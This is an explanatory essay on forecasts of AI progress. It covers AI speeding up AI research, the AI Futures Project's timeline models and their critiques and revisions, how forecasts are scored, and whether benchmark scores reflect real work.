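Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must be larger after several months than at the start just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI would need to make researchers roughly ten times as fast. This means speeding up everything they do, including thinking, reading and typing, which is worth far more than giving each of them nine colleagues.

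The result depends heavily on the second step. If research compute grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli supposes, a 2.5-fold increase in algorithmic progress would need only a 2.5-fold increase in labour before the third step. Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report in informal polls, but METR gives such polls very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for basing part of its February risk report on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

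Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code is as good and as concise as before, he concludes that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the condition on code quality and length is hard to meet because AI can easily produce more lines than a job needs. In spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treated even a fourfold gain as very unlikely. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up overall progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's figure was well above his forecast.

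### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

The feedback loop that Christiano described will keep progress accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the next one gets harder. In an invented example, computing power stays fixed and the first step in ability takes 12 months. Each step makes research 1.5 times as productive, and each step needs 1.3 times as much research as the one before. The next two steps then take 10.4 and 9 months, so progress keeps speeding up. If each step instead needs 1.8 times as much research as the one before, the next two steps take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI helps research just as much.

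Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's results imply for each:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise in the index came with a large increase in the amount of research work that AI could do. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **From more labour to more effective research.** Some economists expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest version of that view, but the shortage may still appear later.
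- **From more research to better AI.** Some of the acceleration came from discoveries that were easier to make than expected, such as the gains from reinforcement learning. He therefore makes a small upward revision here.

His conclusion on the second link assumes that growth in labour sped up while growth in computing power did not. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its research compute faster than before, the past year is weak evidence of what happens when labour grows alone, and it does not refute the economists' view. Estimates of AI's share of the acceleration and of the chance that it will continue therefore depend on the same missing number.

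Davidson treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. He thinks the question of continued acceleration could still go either way. Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. Naam made his low estimate of the feedback before METR's findings were public, and those findings are a reason to raise it. But one year at twice the old pace is too short to show whether each further improvement is getting easier or harder to reach.

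## Forecasts built from models of AI research

A trend line shows how fast AI has improved, but forecasters who think AI will speed up its own development also have to estimate when and by how much. Some therefore model AI research itself, with inputs such as how much coding AI can do and how much that speeds up research. The best-known models come from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published its first with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's forecast dates have since moved by years, first later and then earlier.

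The dates refer to four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder:** an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.
- **Automated coder (AC):** an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI.
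- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

### One run of the 2025 model

*AI 2027* used two methods to forecast a superhuman coder. One started from the date when AI would saturate a benchmark of AI research tasks, and added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. The other, which is simpler, extended METR's time horizon and needed five inputs:

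1. The present horizon at 80% success, which the forecasters set at 15 minutes.
2. The present doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months.
3. The horizon that would be enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
4. The shape of the growth. The forecasters gave similar weight to steady doublings and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
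5. How much AI speeds up research along the way.

A program ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen. The spread of the results gave the probabilities.

We can follow a single run by hand if we leave out the fifth input. By METR's count of 167 hours to a month, ten years of work is about 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double 16.3 times. Steady doublings of 4.5 months would take 73 months in total. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times form a geometric series:

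months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37

Starting from these 37 months, we can change one input at a time:

| Input changed | Months to a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Present horizon of 30 minutes, not 15 | 36 |
| Required horizon of 1.5 months, not ten years | 29 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter, not 10% | 51 |
| Present doubling time of 7 months, not 4.5 | 57 |
| Doublings do not get shorter | 73 |

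The shape of the growth makes the biggest difference, though the doubling time could matter just as much. At nine months, the top of the forecasters' 80% range, the run would take 74 months. But METR's data at least narrow down the present doubling time, while they provide almost no evidence about how quickly future doublings will shorten.

The fifth input brings the date forward. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start (the forecasters' own value), and this rises evenly with progress to three times at the milestone (a value made up for illustration), the 37 months shrink to under 20. This overstates the effect, because AI that writes code does not make new chips arrive sooner.

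### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, mainly targeting the curve with shrinking doublings. The doubling times on that curve add up to 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), at which point the horizon is infinite. The curve therefore reaches any required horizon within 45 months, however short the starting horizon. In the run worked out by hand, starting from 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes would delay a superhuman coder by only eight months. When a Reddit user tried the same starting value in the project's own simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

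titotal also objected that the forecasters had used exactly 10% and exactly 15 minutes in every run, even though METR's measurements had wide error bars and the 10% had little support. The simulated dates were therefore less spread out than they should have been. One argument for the curve was that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Another was that horizons had grown faster since 2024. titotal thought that neither argument favoured this particular curve over the many others that fit the same data. A third argument, that companies now release models sooner after training them, actually pointed towards slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

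The AI Futures Project acknowledged several errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs and all the corrections, the horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A bug in how the code calculated the research speed-up accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

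The forecasters disagreed that the model was bad. They argued that people must make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to start law school, and that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". They also pointed to large mistakes by other forecasters. For example, correcting an earlier model by Tom Davidson had moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. Pointing to these mistakes is a fair defence of the project's competence, but the mistakes are also a reason to distrust the dates that such models produce.

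They also defended growth faster than exponential, and said they should have given it more than the original 45% weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a software engineer does at most about ten years of software work in a career, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman with a finite horizon. Even if the forecasters are right about the distant future, their argument doesn't show when the doublings start to get shorter. In the 2025 model, the doublings get shorter from the very first one, which accounts for most of the effect on the forecast date.

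The error undermined the model more than the forecasters' personal predictions. Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but kept 2027 for the scenario because he still thought it was the single most likely year. Lifland had set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

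### From 2031 back to 2027

The main revisions were:

| When | Forecast | Earlier median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, after the critique | Superhuman coder, horizon method with Lifland's inputs | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, new model | Three to five years earlier | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, all authors | | Slightly earlier |
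| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland | About 2030 | 2027 |

These dates refer to different milestones, and some are a model's output while others are a person's own judgment, so they do not form a single series.

In December 2025 the project replaced the old model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the three-to-five-year delay to a smaller speed-up of research before AI fully automates coding. The corrections made after titotal's critique probably also explain part of it. The May 2031 date comes from 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), which also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 attributed the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips, which was not the main reason the forecasters gave. He had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling, and recommended using the new one for thought experiments.

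The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters had partly reversed the delay by April. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier by about the same amount, partly because of the team's experience of using Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on a forum copy of the update gave early 2031 as his median for the full automation of AI research and described where he stood between Kokotajlo and Lifland. He withdrew the description after looking more closely, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

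In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, though the forecast dates hardly moved. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

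Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
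| Required uplift of 32x, not 20x | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, not five | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4x, not 2x | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x, not 2x | 44 |

The required level now matters much less than it did with time horizons, which was the purpose of the change. But the forecast depends heavily on how much AI helps today, and people disagree about that. The 4x figure, the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, gives an automated coder in September 2027. The 1.04x figure, which comes from a METR study and which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, gives one in spring 2030.

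The shorter doubling time also comes from estimates by Anthropic's staff, which rose on average from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, released during that time, was better than Anthropic's usual trend would predict. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

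In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and automation speeds up the research that produces the next models. The August version also accounts for the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds a third method, based on revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look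 at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

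Since August, the project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. If a government or the companies slow development, a missed date will not count against the forecast. That is reasonable for a warning about what could happen, but it will make the forecast harder to score.

### The surprise of November 2026

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that using AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance for November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three authors'. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now expected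 one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

They used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
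| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It matters because AI could write all the code and people might still have to decide what to try. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks whose results can be checked.

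The last method gives the earliest date because it also includes the extra speed from further automation, and because AI's research taste already matches a median researcher's in the typical surviving run. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because growth from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November was slower than in most runs that had passed the first test.

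Selecting runs in this way works only if the model is basically sound and had the wrong inputs. But when fewer than 4% of runs match what happened, the model may be wrong. Suppose someone had been 80% sure that it was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if it was not. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.032, for a sound model and 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.06, for an unsound one, so that person should now be only about 35% sure that the model is sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why it had failed, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling could contain errors.

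### Responsive or too loose?

The November revision looks like a response to evidence. The forecasters had published their probabilities in August, and METR then reported something they had considered very unlikely, so keeping the old date would have been hard to justify. Most of their November methods are simple extrapolations that do not need the full model, and these also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

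Medians can also make a change in a forecast look larger than it is. The 2025 corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder 27 months later, but the forecast probability of one by the end of 2027 was still 30%. Someone would have had much the same reason to prepare for that possibility before and after the corrections.

The 2025 revisions further support the view that the model is too loose. They came mostly from code fixes and changed assumptions, so they show little about whether AI was progressing more slowly than expected. The December revision looks worse in hindsight. The forecasters delayed their dates largely because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding, but eleven months later METR's report implied that this speed-up was already larger than in almost any run of their latest model.

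The forecasters' own judgment was not much steadier. In August 2026 Lifland was glad he had trusted his instinct over the 2025 model, and thought 2030 looked like the better date for a superhuman coder. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, the November revision was a late response to evidence.

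These models help identify which unknowns matter, and they led the project to replace an input nobody could estimate with one people can at least try to measure. They constrain the date much less, because reasonable people can choose inputs that give dates years apart. The November forecast depends most on the 1.7x figure. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, that figure falls below about 1.45x, and the case for 2027 weakens.

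In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions the other main input. Citing data from inside OpenAI, he argues that the length of real research tasks AI can complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

The November forecast can be checked soon, because half of the full model's surviving runs produce a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. If the companies haven't slowed down but still depend on human researchers in summer 2027, that will be evidence against the model. It won't be decisive, because the other half of the runs take longer.

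## Whose forecasts have come true?

Many predictions for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. AI experts and professional forecasters mostly underestimated how well models would score on tests. People who expected rapid progress predicted test scores more accurately, but they made larger mistakes about AI's effects, overestimating some and underestimating others.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and a question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months, which nobody can score because it contains no number. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is easier to score, as long as someone first defines superintelligence.

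The usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average it over all their questions, and lower is better. Suppose one event happens and another doesn't:

- Forecaster A gave them 80% and 30%: (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065
- Forecaster B gave them 60% each: (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26

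Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so B would have done slightly better by admitting ignorance.

Calibration is a narrower standard. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many questions. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. For example, someone who gives every day of the year the average chance of rain is well calibrated but can't tell you whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

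For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. If results keep falling above the medians, the forecasters are underestimating. This is hard to judge for AI, because one good model can beat the forecasts on five tests at once, and those five results are little more evidence of underestimation than one would be.

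### Who answers, and what they are asked

The research group AI Impacts surveys thousands of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. These researchers know the technology, but few have a track record as forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Since the forecast moved 13 years in a single year, the researchers probably did not hold the earlier date very firmly.

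Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and its Community Prediction combines all users' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* distinguishes it from the site's Pro Forecasters, a small group of top professionals. The Community Prediction has been well calibrated on questions whose answers are now known, but that does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

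The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

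Those dates are far later than the one on Metaculus, but the panel was answering a harder question. LEAP's definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's definition is less demanding than many others. Lifland's date of 2027 is for AI that can take over AI research, which might come well before AI that outperforms nearly all lawyers and accountants.

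The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving by roughly the late 2050s.

Some of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same precise question. The institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

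LEAP's AGI question will count as answered when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so panelists have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. Such answers are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

### Test scores that came early

In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions, on AI and other subjects, that had come due by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But language models scored much higher than either group expected on MATH (competition problems),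 MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Their skill on other subjects did not help them here, perhaps because they assumed that the world changes slowly, which is usually a safe assumption.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025. Between 20 November and 20 December, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

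The test had only 15 problems, though. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so their error of four or five years comes to about three problems. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about one time in 20.

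In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implied doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend, although the horizon had recently been doubling almost twice as fast. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

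The same panel's median date for eight-hour tasks, 2030, looks too late for the same reason. If the horizon doubled only every seven months from Mythos onward, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the panel would be right only if progress slowed sharply.

Language models make the same kind of mistake when they forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six models tested predicted scientific advances later, on average, than they happened.

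### A year of forecasts by people who expected rapid progress

The AI Digest, a website about AI, ran a survey for 2025 that drew a very different crowd. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 people who answered, most of whom the site had recruited through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

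| Question | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
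| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group predicted test scores well. Two results were almost exactly as forecast, two were higher and one was lower. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so skill at predicting next year's test scores is little evidence for anyone's view of the next decade. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect scores to rise fast and still think they are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is.

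The forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own median forecast. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which was four months out of date. The up-to-date figure was about $6.4 billion, but many people expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion.

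The group's median forecasts also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. Still, even people who were worried about AI had underestimated how soon models would help non-experts with dangerous biology.

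### A prediction that looked too low within weeks

Cotra came third of the 421. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the year, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks by the end of December. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with a time horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them every time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that after ten more months of progress, agents would probably not still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

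Her mistake was mostly in the growth rate she assumed. She started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon, assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. The trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours, and the trend within 2025 about 54. She concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year instead of the previous seven. That rule would have worked well this time, but it relies on fewer models, so one lucky release would skew its forecasts.

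METR's tests cannot show which of her two numbers is more accurate, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Her correction is a well-informed judgment, but it may never be scored as a forecast.

She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and engineers and lose only 25% of its speed. Other forecasters told her this was too high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. With a few weeks of the year left, companies still depend on their researchers, so this will almost certainly not happen in time. Her Brier penalty would be only 0.01, and one such result does not show that 10% was too high.

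### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", which made their predictions easier to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, the forecasters calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. If something took twelve months and the scenario had allowed six, the pace was 50%.

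The forecasters estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first. If everything continued at 65%, the scenario's rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking up 2027.

The largest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best model's score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were within two months of one another, while the scenario had one company leading by three to nine months. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also correctly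 described agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, expensive and most useful to programmers.

Other grades depended on choices the graders made. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the curve the forecasters first published, which contained an error. The forecast of how much AI would help researchers scored badly, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated that help at the start. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had once believed for early 2025. It thought the low grade was arguably too harsh.

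In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Its authors had also removed some old predictions from the list, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly, so part of the rise may come from the new list. They called their prediction about how much the public would care about AI their biggest error. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which as far as they knew had not happened.

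Then METR published its findings at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as it does five months later in the scenario. In February, the scenario's forecast of this speedup had received one of its worst grades.

The length of tasks that AI can do has not kept up in the same way. In a typical model run at the scenario's speed, AI completes tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Mythos managed about three hours in May, so the task length would have to double more than five times in under eight months. Naam finds a similar shortfall in data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Either AI can speed up research a great deal while still far less capable than in the scenario, or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high. Only the first explanation would support the scenario's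 forecast of 2027.

Kokotajlo had an earlier success with a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. He listed three exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024; an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025; and a predicted wave of AI-written propaganda did not come. Alexander is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

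### Company leaders and sceptics

Heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions with dates attached, usually without giving a probability. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. For programming this was roughly right. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But the agents that companies advertised as personal assistants, able to book a trip or order dinner, struggled to find users. Because Altman wrote "might", it is hard to count his prediction as wrong outside programming.

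Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The 90% forecast had not come true for the software industry by September. Amodei later said it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he had not originally specified whose code he meant. The share of lines AI writes is also a poor measure of its contribution, since people may still decide what to build and check the result.

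The same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but said the prediction would have been better with a clearer definition and intermediate predictions. By early December 2026 no company had announced such a system, and even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 mostly expect it later that year.

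Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The eighth, that open-source models would fade, clearly failed.

Sceptics have announced a plateau several times. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, a year before GPT-4. In November 2024 he said it was confirmed that language models had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI announced o3 the next month, and according to Epoch AI's figures the best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

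Marcus had a point about the size of training runs. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that by the end of 2025 no leading company had completed one much larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February. But developers found other ways to improve their models, and a forecast of a slowdown because one method will run out depends on nothing replacing that method. The simple curve that Ge and colleagues fitted also failed within months. Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027 will be a better test of the sceptical case, because he gave a reason and set a date in advance.

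### Forecasts of AI's effects

People who expected rapid progress have tended to overestimate effects that depend on how the public or governments react, such as public concern, propaganda and a national AI effort in China. Revenue is the big exception. One of the graders of the *AI 2027* scenario wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved even further ahead of the scenario since the first grading.

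Economists expect little effect on growth. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public in 2026. They described a slow, a moderate and a rapid path for AI up to 2030, and asked how likely each was and what it would do to the economy. The investment commentator Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises the answers:

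| AI progress to 2030 | Expected effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Slow | Essentially none |
| Moderate | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year |
| Rapid | Substantial, but growth above 4% a year only according to people in the AI industry |

An extra 0.2 points a year for five years would leave the economy about 1% larger. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities for the three paths, so these economists and the people who expect an economic explosion disagree mostly about what AI would do once it was capable. Klement suspects that the AI specialists' higher growth forecasts partly serve their own interests.

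None of these growth forecasts has reached its target date. Superforecasters' and experts' record on test scores suggests that the rapid path is likelier than they say, but neither that record nor the surprise over revenue shows that they are wrong about what would follow from it. The three companies' revenue was running at $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025, about 0.1% of American output, so it could have been double or half what a forecaster expected without visibly changing growth.

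## Do test scores carry over to real work?

Higher test scores partly carry over to real work. Agents fail more often on the jobs people give them than on benchmark tasks of the same length. If that gap stays constant, forecasts based on benchmarks have the pace of progress right and are at most a few years early. If it is growing, they also have the pace wrong. The best evidence comes from inside OpenAI, and what it shows about the gap depends on how reliable an agent has to be.

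### Why benchmarks run ahead of practice

Most benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, and much of what people do at work is not like that. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- A program scores every task, so the tasks are less open-ended and call for fewer value judgments.
- No other agents take part, so a model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone.
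- Few tasks require a model to use a limited resource efficiently.
- Few tasks punish mistakes.

AI systems quickly got much better at the freelance jobs that Christiano cites, which resemble paid work, as well as at METR's tasks. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Real work also has complications that tests leave out. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that a task at work is often tied to others and may depend on other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, or the goal changes halfway through. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is good.

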